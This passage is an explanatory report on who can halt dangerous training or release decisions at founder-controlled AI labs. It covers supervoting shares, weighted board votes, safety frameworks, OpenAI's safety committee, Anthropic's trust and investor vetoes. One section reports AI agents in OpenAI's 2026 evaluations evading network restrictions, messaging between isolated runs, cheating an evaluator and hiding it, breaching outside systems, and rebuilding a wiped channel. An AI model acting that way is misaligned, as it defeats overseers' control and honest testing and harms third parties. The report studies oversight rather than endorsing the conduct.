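# Who Can Stop a Dangerous Training or Release Decision at a Founder-Controlled AI Lab

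## What does it mean for a founder to control an AI lab?

AI labs are companies that train large general-purpose AI models. Venture capital funds finance many of the newer ones, and some of these are founder-controlled, meaning that one founder or a small group of founders can decide the votes of the directors or the shareholders regardless of what everyone else wants. This matters for safety because, under company law, the board of directors is supposed to restrain the chief executive. If a founder wants to keep training or release a model that the lab's own researchers think is dangerous, the founder can override the directors' objections. Any check on the founder would then have to come from elsewhere, possibly from the lab's staff, investors, suppliers or insurers, or from courts or governments.

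### Two ways to win every vote

In an ordinary startup, the shareholders elect the directors, the directors appoint and can dismiss the chief executive, and the chief executive runs the company from day to day. Founders begin with almost all the shares and sell some in each round of funding. Investors often get board seats along with their shares. Greg Sands of the venture firm Costanoa Ventures told Garfinkle (2025), in *The new extreme in ‘founder friendly’ deals*, that these seats accumulate over the rounds until the investors control the board. After that, the founder remains chief executive only while the investors like the results.

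Supervoting shares, which carry more votes than ordinary ones, can let founders outvote all other shareholders while owning a small part of the company. If founders hold a fraction *f* of all the shares, and each of their shares carries *k* votes, they cast *kf* votes against everyone else's 1 − *f*. They have exactly half the votes when *f* = 1/(*k* + 1), and a majority if they hold any more than that. The threshold is one eleventh of the company, about 9%, at ten votes a share, and 1/101, a little under 1%, at a hundred. For example, in a company with 10,100 shares, a founder with 100 shares carrying 100 votes each would have 10,000 votes, as many as the owners of the other 10,000 shares combined.

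A weighted board vote gives some directors more votes than others. Delaware, where most venture-backed American startups incorporate, lets a company's charter do this. The most extreme version gives the founder as many votes as all the other directors together, plus one. With *n* other directors holding one vote each, the founder always has a majority, with *n* + 1 of the 2*n* + 1 votes. A founder with a fixed five votes could outvote four other directors but not six. Under the "plus one" formula, the founder's votes grow with the board, so investors can't outvote the founder by adding directors.

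Supervoting shares and a weighted board vote each cover a weakness in the other. A founder with only supervoting shares can still be outvoted on the board and must then use the shares to replace the directors, who may already have appointed a new chief executive. A founder with only the weighted vote cannot be outvoted on the board, but hostile shareholders might vote the founder off it, and the founder would then lose the weighted vote along with the seat.

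### Thinking Machines Lab: the reported terms

Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer until September 2024 and then cofounded Thinking Machines Lab, which she runs. In spring 2025 The Information obtained documents sent to potential investors in a $2 billion funding round led by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. Under their terms, Murati's vote on the board would equal the votes of all the other directors plus one. With four other directors, she would have 5 votes of 9. Garfinkle, citing the same outlet, adds that the founding team's shares would carry 100 times the votes of standard shares, which is the 1/101 case above.

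Lawyers told The Information that this degree of control had no precedent, though Sands had just come across a similar arrangement at a defense AI startup. Nnamdi Okike of 645 Ventures told Garfinkle that such a term defeats the purpose of a board, since the other directors no longer have a real say in major decisions. Don Butler of Thomvest Ventures thought investors would accept it because they risked little money. A large technology company would probably pay a billion dollars or two just to hire the team, so investors could expect their money back in the worst case, and in the best case they would own part of the next Google. Justin Stevens of Overlap Holdings said such terms are sometimes only a written record of who is in charge anyway.

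The Information listed acquisition offers, the firing of executives and executive pay as matters subject to Murati's vote. The list does not include training runs or model releases, which a chief executive can usually decide without asking the board. The weighted vote still affects those decisions indirectly. A normal board that disliked a release could order the chief executive to hold it back, or replace the chief executive. OpenAI's directors replaced theirs in November 2023, when they fired Sam Altman and Murati became interim chief executive for a few days. Under the reported terms, no majority of Murati's own directors could fire her.

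Neither Thinking Machines nor its lead investor, Andreessen Horowitz, has publicly confirmed the control terms, though they are well reported by a newsroom that had seen documents. Those documents described a deal that had not yet closed. Maginative's *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Raises $2B for Thinking Machines* repeated the board term in June 2025 as part of the finished round, but Bloomberg's *Murati's Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) attributed even the sum and the valuation to unnamed people. Thinking Machines declined to comment to Bloomberg and to Garfinkle, and Andreessen Horowitz did not answer Garfinkle's questions.

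New investment can also change existing terms. Garfinkle notes that if a company disappoints, investors in its next round tend to write ordinary governance back into the contract. In March, Thinking Machines Lab (2026) announced a "significant investment" from the chipmaker Nvidia and a plan to deploy at least a gigawatt of Nvidia's systems, but did not mention control terms. In September, The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported that the venture firm Accel was in talks to lead a new round. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*, put the round at $5 billion to $6 billion, at a valuation of at least $40 billion before the investment, and attributed the details to a briefing Andreessen Horowitz gave its own backers. On November 6, a Russian report, Стаценко's *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь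 $5 млрд*, said the company was still preparing the round.

None of this coverage mentions votes, so whether the 2026 money changed Murati's position is unknown. Her bargaining position is also hard to judge from outside. A valuation above $40 billion is more than three times the $12 billion of July 2025, which suggests she can keep her terms. But the company had reportedly been discussing $50 billion by November 2025, and it has since lost much of its founding team. A reasonable working assumption is that the 2025 terms still stand.

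The departures also raise doubt about who now holds the supervoting shares. The Next Web (2026) counted five members of the founding group who had gone to Meta, three who had returned to OpenAI and one who had joined xAI. The founding team, not Murati alone, reportedly held the 100-vote shares. Startups often make founders earn their shares over several years, and charters often turn supervoting shares into ordinary ones when the holder sells. It is not known whether Thinking Machines has either rule. Without them, people who work for competitors could now hold some of the founders' votes. A group of founders keeps control only while its members vote together, and this group had quarrelled before it broke up. Contrary Research's *Thinking Machines Lab* reports that three senior colleagues proposed that Murati give the final say on technical decisions to Barret Zoph, a cofounder and the chief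 technology officer. Murati later fired Zoph, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*, and the other two quit during the meeting where she announced it.

Murati has argued that AI companies leave consequential decisions in too few hands. In an interview covered in The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (2026), she said she worried less about any one leader's character than about the absence of structural checks. If the reported terms are right, her own company clearly has this problem.

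### Who controls the other labs

Elon Musk's xAI is the best documented case, because SpaceX acquired it and then had to publish a prospectus before selling shares to the public. Each Class A share, the kind on sale, carries one vote, and each Class B share carries ten, Fortune (2026) reported from the filing. Under SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of that prospectus, the Class B holders elect a majority of the board by themselves. Musk therefore picks that majority as long as he holds most of the Class B votes, and he picks the remaining directors too while he has a majority of all votes. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) put his voting power at 85.1% in May 2026, and AFP's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026) forecast that it would be above 82% on listing. Only a Class B vote can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director, so he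 can lose his job only by voting against himself, according to a protest letter from fund overseers quoted in Fortune (2026).

It is unknown who controls Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever cofounded. The lab has no product and says little about itself. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reported in July that Nvidia had taken a substantial stake, but the size of a stake does not show how many votes come with it.

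More public information is available about Ineffable Intelligence, the London lab of former Google DeepMind researcher David Silver, because Britain keeps a public register of companies. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*, found in the register that the investor Geordie Rose set up the company in November 2025 and that Silver became a director in January 2026. A month later, Rose was no longer a "person with significant control", the register's term for someone who holds more than a quarter of the shares or votes or has comparable influence. Silver is plainly the central figure, but it is unknown whether he can outvote the investors who put in $1.1 billion.

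Anthropic is a mixed case. Its filing for a public listing creates five classes of common stock and offers only one of them for sale, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A trust separate from the ordinary shareholders elects some of the directors. Whether the founders could win a vote alone depends on how many votes each class carries and who holds it, not on the number of classes.

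### Five decisions, and which of them a lab can take back

"Stopping a dangerous model" can mean stopping any of several decisions, and they differ in how much a later change of mind can repair.

| Decision | What the lab can still undo | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a training run (the computation, often weeks or months long, that produces a model) | It can halt the run at any point | The money and time already spent |
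| Continuing a run after a warning | It can halt the run and delete the model | Harm the model did while running, and any stolen copy |
| Internal use, by the lab's own staff and systems | It can withdraw access | Code, research and newer models that came out of that use |
| Deployment, which makes the model available to others | It can switch off access on its own servers | Whatever users have already done with the model |
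| Open-weight release, which publishes the model's parameters | It can stop offering the download | The release itself, since anyone may keep and run a copy |

Only the last decision, releasing a model's weights openly, is wholly irreversible, and for some of these companies it is an ordinary business choice. Thinking Machines released its Inkling model with open weights on July 15, 2026 (Wheatley, 2026, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access*). Nothing suggests that Inkling is dangerous, but if it had been, anyone with the power to object would have had to do so before that date.

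Events at OpenAI in 2026 are strong evidence that a lab can't safely put off the decisions higher in the table and rely on its power to cancel a release. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who holds authority over frontier AI, summarises the findings of a scientific panel set up by the United Nations. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got around network restrictions, passed messages between runs that OpenAI meant to keep apart, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a separate company. No human directed the individual steps. OpenAI rebuilt the service the agents had been using and wiped their message board, but the agents built another within days of the evaluations restarting. All of this happened during training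 and testing, so a power that covers only releases would have come too late.

### What it takes to stop a founder

A veto point is a person or body whose refusal would in fact stop one of these decisions. The refusal may rest on a formal veto, which is a right to stop the decision, written in a law, charter or contract. For example, an investor has a formal veto over the sale of the company if the charter requires the investor's consent. The refusal may instead rest on leverage, which is the ability to make the decision too difficult or damaging to carry out, without a right to forbid it. Engineers have leverage over a training run if their resignation would leave nobody able to finish it.

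If a founder refuses to back down, the holder of a formal veto can ask a court to enforce it, but only for the acts listed in the document that grants it. A contract that protects an investment is more likely to list a sale of the company than a training run. People can use leverage against any decision, but it fails if the founder is willing to accept the consequences, and it often hurts those who use it. Engineers who resign lose their salaries, for example, and a supplier that cuts off a lab loses a customer. Founder control removes the board's usual formal veto, but it does not by itself affect the rights or leverage that other people hold.

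For any of those other people to count as a veto point, four conditions have to hold:

1. They learn of the danger, and understand it, before the decision has done its damage.
2. They have a formal veto or leverage over that particular decision.
3. They are willing to use it, at whatever cost to themselves.
4. They can act in time.

Doing well on one condition does not make up for failing another. A regulator with sweeping powers that learns of a training run only after it has ended fails the first and fourth conditions. An investor with a board seat may see everything and be free to complain loudly, yet have no vote that can change the decision. The first condition is also harder to meet than it looks. Even inside OpenAI, engineers who noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May did not grasp its wider significance until an audit about two months later, in July.

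Rosenbacke and colleagues define control similarly, as an effective ability to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent, interrupt or constrain the action while that can still change the outcome. Detection corresponds to the first condition and timing to the fourth. They conclude that control over an irreversible decision exists only if someone can intervene beforehand, which for an open-weight release means before publication. They also distinguish technical control, whether anyone can halt the system, from institutional control, whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that it should halt. The four conditions concern institutional control and assume a working off-switch. The agents' rebuilt message board gives some reason to doubt that assumption.

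The definitions differ on two points. Rosenbacke and colleagues aim to describe a good arrangement, so they want authority to sit with identifiable people who must answer for failing to use it. The four conditions concern only what would happen, so they include leverage that nobody designed or answers for, such as a threat of mass resignation. The paper also relies on accountability to make people willing to act, while the four conditions treat willingness as a separate requirement, because a fully accountable official may still back down.

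The paper applies a stricter standard of proof, treating a stop authority that nobody has used or tested as a claim rather than a fact. A charter right that has gone unused for years is poor evidence of what its holder would do against a founder with a training run half finished. Few powers over AI labs would meet this standard today, so it makes sense to look at what happened when someone tried to use a similar power, in other industries if necessary.

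## Can anyone inside the lab overrule the founder?

Most large AI labs have some internal check besides the ordinary board vote. Written safety rules, safety committees and independent directors are common, and a few labs also have a separate body meant to protect the company's mission. Whether any of these can bind a founder depends mainly on who can appoint, dismiss or overrule the people doing the checking. If the founder can do all three, the check is only advisory.

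| Check | Who sets it up | Who can remove or override it | Does it bind a founder who controls the board? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Management, often with the board's approval | The same people, by rewriting it | No, unless a law or contract holds the lab to it |
| Safety committee of the company's own board | A majority of the board | A majority of the board | No |
| Independent directors | Whoever elects the board | Whoever has the votes to replace them | No, since they can object but cannot win a vote |
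| Mission trust or nonprofit parent | The company's founders at first, then usually its own members | Whoever its founding documents name | Only if the founder can't dissolve it or replace its members |

### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a document stating which model capabilities a lab treats as dangerous and what the lab will do when they appear. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated alternative decides whether the model is safe enough to release, and the group cannot veto that decision.

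At xAI, Elon Musk's control of the board matters more than the wording of the framework. Anyone the framework assigns a release decision works for Musk, who can overrule that person or have the framework rewritten. Much the same is true at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*.

Frameworks can still influence managers who take them seriously. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some training and evaluation work because its Astra model was approaching the framework's "Critical" level for cyberattack capability. It also began rewriting the framework and added monitoring that requires about 20% extra computing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra*. A model at this level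 can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

But the framework had no safeguards ready for such a model. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, points out that the company had promised to add them before any model became that capable. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28, and the coalition argues that it was improvising the safeguards as it went. OpenAI's management decided when to stop the run and when to restart it.

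Some of these promises have more legal force than others. Tyler Johnston of the watchdog Midas Project explained to Fortune (2026) that SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, allows a lab to change its safety plan but not to violate it or lie about it. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second, narrower document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice. Not For Private Gain, which compared the two documents, says the new one leaves out the promise to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level and mostly covers models that OpenAI deploys to outsiders. The narrower document is the one that exposes OpenAI to penalties under SB 53 if the company breaks it.

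Anthropic went further in February 2026 and withdrew a central promise of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had committed the company to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic took a similar position in its later prospectus, where it said it would accept outside evaluators working inside the company but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too.

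There is a reasonable case for Anthropic dropping its 2023 promise, since a lab that pauses alone may let less careful rivals take the lead. But the same argument was available when the company made the promise. Anthropic could drop it through its own procedures, without approval from a court or regulator, and a founder who controls a lab's board could quickly do the same.

### Safety committees and independent directors

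A board can create a safety committee with the power to delay releases, but a board majority can usually also change the committee's members, narrow its powers or abolish it. Under the terms reported for Thinking Machines, Mira Murati holds a majority of the board's votes by herself, so a committee there could delay a release for as long as she agreed to the delay.

Independent directors have a similar problem. "Independent" normally means that a director has no job at the company and no close financial tie to it, but the founder may still be able to outvote or replace them. Independent directors do have some leverage, because they can ask awkward questions, have their objections recorded in the minutes, and resign in public.

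A board can be too generous in calling its directors independent. At OpenAI, the board of the commercial company decides which of its own members count as independent. Not For Private Gain notes that two recent appointees, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run businesses that are large enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website.

### OpenAI's committee and the California memorandum

OpenAI has put its safety committee outside the company that the committee checks. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the commercial company and appoints its directors, so Altman does not have founder control in the sense used here. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit set out this arrangement in an agreement with the state, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Its main terms on safety are these:

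- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit. It can require safeguards up to and including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- A contract between the nonprofit and the company gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board only, but may attend all of the company's board meetings and receives whatever information its directors regularly get.
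- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and must ignore the shareholders' financial interests.

Much of this was not new, since OpenAI (2025) had already stated in February of that year that the committee could delay a release until it was satisfied. But an outsider now has a say in whether the committee keeps that power. The nonprofit must notify the attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority, and either side can take a dispute to a San Francisco court. The memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing, so Altman could not cancel it even with the whole board's support.

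The committee has also used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that it had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had held up models many other times. He said nobody had pushed back. This is better evidence than most internal checks can offer, since Rosenbacke and colleagues treat a stop authority that has never been used as a mere claim. The evidence is still incomplete, because OpenAI has not disclosed which models were involved or how long the delays lasted. And if, as Kolter said, nobody pushed back, the delays don't show whether the committee could overcome resistance.

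The committee's record on training is much less reassuring. On June 27, 2026, OpenAI's incident responders linked suspicious agent activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI resumed the evaluations on July 7. The attack on Hugging Face came out of this work. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about the earlier warnings. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they have their own staff. The committee's remit covers development as well as deployment, so it probably had the authority to step in, but it may not have known about the problem.

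The committee depends on OpenAI's employees for nearly everything it knows, so the state of the company's safety teams matters. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Another weakness is that most of the nonprofit directors who oversee the company also sit on its commercial board. Until September 2026, Kolter was the only exception. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, then became the second, and he can observe the company's board meetings but not vote. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap it is hard for directors not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits". The agreement itself might also change. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, told Fortune (2026)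 that if the structure gets in the way of a good stock market listing, OpenAI may well go back to the attorneys general and ask them to modify it.

This design would be hard to repeat at a founder-controlled lab. California had bargaining power because OpenAI began as a charity, and the attorney general supervises charitable assets. No charity ever controlled Thinking Machines or xAI. Their founders would have to agree voluntarily to a committee they could not dismiss, and find an outsider able to enforce that agreement.

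### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic divides control between its founders and a trust. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in the company, and it can elect and remove four of the seven directors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single share belonging to the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. The founders can therefore win an ordinary shareholder vote but cannot choose most of the board.

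Dario Amodei, the chief executive, can't use the share alone, because most of the co-founders have to agree on how to use it. Lichtenberg explains that if they can't agree, the share follows the split among public shareholders, and that it disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

This puts the trust in charge of the board on paper, but its control has been less clear in practice. The trust's appointees first became a majority in April 2026, according to a company statement quoted by the business ethicist Ewan Kingston. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. By early October the trust had not filled his seat, which left three trust-appointed directors and three others, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the charter then in force. That charter let the chief executive break ties, as long as he was a director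 and had no conflict of interest. So for at least four months, the trust's directors could not have outvoted Amodei and the other two.

A supermajority of stockholders can also terminate the trust and remove the directors it appointed. Fried and Reiter's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* calls this a "kill switch", but it was written before the founders received their 50.1%, and it treats the switch as a power for investors. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees get their own class of stock, which votes only on certain limited matters, and Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described it as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. If Mowshowitz is right, the trust can resist the founders only while the employees don't side with them. The trust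 agreement presumably contains the exact rule, but it was still not public in early October.

The trustees choose their own successors, but the founders helped choose the first ones. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law described the arrangement to Stokel-Walker as "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The four current trustees are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz considers this a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems fair, since trustees with these backgrounds would need someone else to tell them that a training run had become dangerous.

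Even a well-informed trust might not be able to act in time. Anthropic's prospectus does not clearly state who would decide whether to release a powerful but potentially dangerous model, and Frazier found no explicit requirement that the board decide. The trust must be told in advance about a few actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, and could then act through its directors. Otherwise, it could stop a release only by persuading its directors to overrule Amodei or replacing them with others who would, whereas OpenAI's committee can halt a release itself.

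### Is founder control itself a safeguard?

Some people think a founder with full control is safer than any of these arrangements. An ordinary chief executive who halts an expensive training run may lose the job, because investors want a return on their money. A founder whom nobody can dismiss could halt it in minutes, without waiting for a committee. Founders also don't want to die, so one who came to believe that a model might kill everyone would have as good a reason to stop as anybody.

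The poor record of the alternatives gives this argument some support. Fried and Reiter studied what they call self-appointed mission guardians, people who can override investors for the sake of a company's stated purpose. They share the usual worry that guardians will do too little, but argue that guardians may also do too much, and so harm both the investors and the mission.

Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to a group of independent directors who would choose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021, these directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of its Israeli licensee. Boycotts, lawsuits and divestment by several American states followed, and Unilever lost billions in market value. In 2022, Unilever overrode the directors and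 gave the licensee what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, so the directors' decision led to permanent sales where they had tried to end them.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in OpenAI's failed attempt to fire Altman in 2023, after which several safety-minded researchers left to start competing labs. These two companies are the only ones Fried and Reiter know of that fully insulated guardians from investors.

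There are only two cases, and neither closely matches the problem here. The ice cream dispute concerned a permanent change in business policy, while a safety committee may only need to delay a product by a few weeks. OpenAI's case is also disputed, since an independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not safety concerns. Kolter's two uncontested delays are counterevidence, though outsiders know little about them. Fried and Reiter's remedy doesn't favour founders either, because it would let investors fire the guardians, and investors can't fire anyone under founder control.

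The bigger problem with relying on the founder is that protection from dismissal, which lets them pause against the investors' wishes, also lets them carry on against the advice of the whole safety team. The founder's wish to survive helps only if they recognise the danger. A founder who has misjudged a model will feel just as confident as one who has judged it correctly, and nobody inside the company can overrule them.

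Murati's complaint about missing structural checks rests on much the same point. In that June 2026 interview, she also warned that well-intentioned organisations can drift when oversight is too weak, according to LatestLY. She said her decisions during the 2023 crisis had felt clear at the time, but she now wishes she had pushed for more information, according to The News International's *Former OpenAI CTO returns after 18 months with warning for AI industry* (2026). Her experience suggests that a leader can be sincere and confident while missing important facts.

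Across the industry, labs under one person's control will probably differ more in their caution than labs run by boards, because nobody moderates an unusual founder. As a rough illustration, suppose there are five such labs and each founder independently has a one in ten chance of being reckless. The chance that at least one is reckless is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. An unusually careful founder elsewhere does little to offset this, since pausing one lab does not pause the others. Someone who thinks cautious, committee-run labs are all heading for disaster anyway might still prefer the variety because at least one founder could break away, though that founder would need some way to stop the other labs.

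Investors are also probably not the main thing preventing founders from pausing, because founders who control their companies still face pressure from competitors. Anthropic's co-founders now have votes that investors cannot outweigh, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. Yet according to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the company's central plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that fails.

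## What can investors block by contract?

Investors in a startup usually negotiate contracts that forbid the company to do certain things without their consent. These rights don't depend on board votes, so they can bind even a founder who controls the board. An investor with a veto over releases could stop a dangerous one. But the standard contracts are meant to protect the investors' money, and they restrict a lab's technical decisions only incidentally.

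Many American venture deals start from templates published by the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the industry's trade body. The two most relevant here are the charter, which creates the investors' shares and lists what the company may not do without their approval, and the investors' rights agreement, a private contract mainly about information. The NVCA revised the whole set in October 2025, and Foley & Lardner's *Breaking Down the October 2, 2025 NVCA Updates* (2025) mentions no change to investors' vetoes in the charter among the main revisions.

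### What the standard vetoes cover

Venture investors normally buy preferred shares, whose owners get their money back from a sale of the company before founders and employees receive anything. A protective provision is a charter clause that forbids listed actions unless the preferred shareholders consent. The table summarises the list in NVCA's *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation* as of September 2023. For some actions, board approval is enough if the directors whom the investors appointed agree.

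| Action | Whose approval it needs | Could it catch a training run or a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Selling, merging or closing the company | Preferred shareholders | Only if the model changes hands in the deal |
| Changing the charter or bylaws | Preferred shareholders (in some deals, only if the change hurts them) | No |
| Issuing shares that rank equal to or above the investors' own | Preferred shareholders | Yes, if the run depends on that money |
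| Borrowing above an agreed limit | Preferred shareholders or investor-appointed directors, depending on the deal | Yes, if the lab borrows to pay for computing |
| Paying dividends or buying back shares | Preferred shareholders, with exceptions | No |
| Creating or enlarging a staff share plan | Investor-appointed directors | Only by making it harder to hire |
| Issuing cryptocurrency tokens | Investor-appointed directors | No |
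| Creating a subsidiary with outside owners, or selling one | Preferred shareholders | Only if the lab puts the work in a joint venture |
| Changing the board's size or a director's number of votes | Preferred shareholders | No |

Nothing in the table covers starting a training run, testing a model or releasing one. The drafters wrote the token clause because token sales worried investors, and they could write a similar veto for dangerous models.

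Some deals add a longer list of matters that require approval from an investor-appointed director. Law Insider's *Matters Requiring Investor Director Approval* gives sample wording. Such lists often include hiring and firing executives, changing the main line of business, and licensing important technology outside the ordinary course of business. The licensing item might cover an open-weight release, since the lab would be licensing its model to everyone. A lab that regularly publishes open models would reply that such releases are part of its ordinary course of business.

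A founder's weighted board vote does not automatically defeat these approval requirements. The model charter requires approval by the board "including" the investors' directors, so a founder who controls the board vote still needs those directors' approval. But that wording is optional, and a founder with enough bargaining power to leave it out can give the board's approval alone.

The veto over new shares is probably the strongest indirect route. A lab that must raise another few billion dollars to train its next model will usually sell preferred shares that rank equal to or above the existing ones, and existing investors can block the sale. The borrowing limit is weaker because deals often exempt equipment leases, bank credit lines and ordinary unpaid bills. A lab would probably need consent to borrow money for a data centre, but might not need it to rent the same computing power and pay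 monthly.

The standard terms give investors little say over a company's budget, even though reviewing it could be a way to catch a large training run. Under NVCA's *[Amended and Restated] Investors’ Rights Agreement* (2025), the company prepares an annual budget, the board approves it, and the larger investors receive a copy. The template does not require the investors' directors to agree, so a founder who controls the board can approve the spending and revise it mid-year.

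### Who votes, and what a court can do

The preferred shareholders vote as a group, and consent usually requires more than half of their shares. Built In's *Founders’ Cheatsheet* adds that some lead investors insist that the majority include them. If one investor holds 40% of the preferred shares and three others hold 20% each, the founder can get consent from the three smaller investors, who together hold 60%, even if the largest objects. But if the charter says the majority must include the largest investor, that investor has a veto.

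Shareholders also have more freedom to refuse than directors do. According to the notes to the NVCA charter, a shareholder can generally vote in its own interest, whereas a director, even one appointed by an investor, owes duties to the company and all its shareholders. An investor could therefore refuse consent simply because it feared a model, but its director would need to believe that refusing was good for the company.

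Courts tend to read investors' protective provisions literally. In a 2019 Delaware case, a merger converted investors' preferred stock into common stock of a new holding company, and the court found that the provisions protecting the preferred stock did not apply. A court is therefore unlikely to read a provision that lists financial transactions as giving investors a right to block a model release.

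If the company takes a listed action without the required consent, the remedy depends partly on how the consent right is worded. In *Fletcher v. ION Geophysical* (2010), a company had issued promissory notes in breach of a preferred shareholder's consent right. The court refused to cancel the notes because money could compensate the shareholder and cancellation might have bankrupted the company. The NVCA template now offers optional wording that makes any such act void from the start. Delaware courts have enforced similar wording in other cases without weighing the harm to each side.

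A court can declare a transaction void, which works well for shares and loans because they exist only through legal recognition. Voiding an open-weight release would do little, because everyone who had downloaded the parameters would still have them. The investor would need an injunction, a court order forbidding the release, before it happened.

### What investors get to know

An investor can ask for an injunction in time only if it knows what the lab is about to do. The rights agreement entitles the larger investors to annual accounts within 180 days of the year's end, quarterly accounts within 45 days, and a quarterly count of the company's shares and options, which lets them calculate their ownership percentage. These documents might show that the lab's computing bill has doubled, but they would not include safety test results, such as a finding that a model had helped a tester design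 a pathogen.

Investors can also inspect the company's premises and books and question its officers, but the company may withhold anything it reasonably and in good faith considers a trade secret or confidential, which probably covers most safety test results. Until the company goes public, the template also has investors waive their separate right under Delaware law to inspect company records.

Some investors negotiate the right to appoint a board observer, who attends meetings and receives the directors' papers but cannot vote. The company can exclude the observer from discussions that would reveal trade secrets or highly confidential information, or put the company at a competitive disadvantage. A debate about a frontier model's dangerous capabilities could easily meet that test. An observer who hears something alarming must keep it confidential. The investor can share it with its own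 lawyers and advisers, and can disclose it when the law or a court requires, but the template has no exception for voluntarily warning the public or a regulator.

One optional clause in the agreement requires the company to tell investors promptly if the government reclassifies its products as a critical technology. Another requires prompt notice of an enforcement action over corruption. An investor could ask for the same kind of notice when an AI model crosses a danger threshold. The template's sample list of company policies includes cash management, harassment, bribery and cybersecurity, but not model safety.

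### Staged funding, and refusing the next round

Investors can also hold back some of their money through staged or "tranched" funding, paying part at the start and the rest when the company reaches agreed milestones. Foley & Lardner give the example of a $10 million round in which investors pay half immediately and half once the company reaches $10 million in annual recurring revenue or wins a regulator's approval. The October 2025 templates were the first to support this structure.

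A milestone could also be a safety condition, such as an outside evaluator's confirmation that the lab's safeguards work. The parties would have to agree on who decides whether the lab has met it. If they choose the board, a founder who controls the board would make the decision. Withholding money is also risky for the investor. Under an optional penalty in the template, an investor that fails to pay a tranche when it is due has its preferred shares converted to common shares, which lack the protective rights. An investor that withheld money over a danger the contract did not mention could therefore lose its other vetoes too.

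Investors may still fund a lab that misses a safety milestone. Mondaq's *Milestone Money* describes fallbacks that include partial payment, an extension or renegotiation. Investors might prefer any of these to letting their investment fail.

Investors can also decline to join the next funding round. They usually have the right, but not the duty, to invest, although some charters include a "pay-to-play" clause that converts the preferred shares of those who stay out. Refusing works only if other investors also refuse, which is unlikely because investors compete to fund AI founders. The Information reported in 2025 that venture capitalists were finding increasingly creative ways to persuade former executives of the leading labs to take their money.

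Refusing money also works slowly, so it is better suited to changing a lab's general direction than to stopping one decision. A lab with $2 billion in the bank that spends $100 million a month can operate for 20 months without new funding. In that time it could start and finish several three-month training runs, even if its investors objected.

### Moelis and section 122(18)

An investor who wants a say over releases could put the veto in a separate contract with the company instead of in its charter. Between 2024 and 2026, Delaware's courts and legislature disagreed about whether such contracts are valid.

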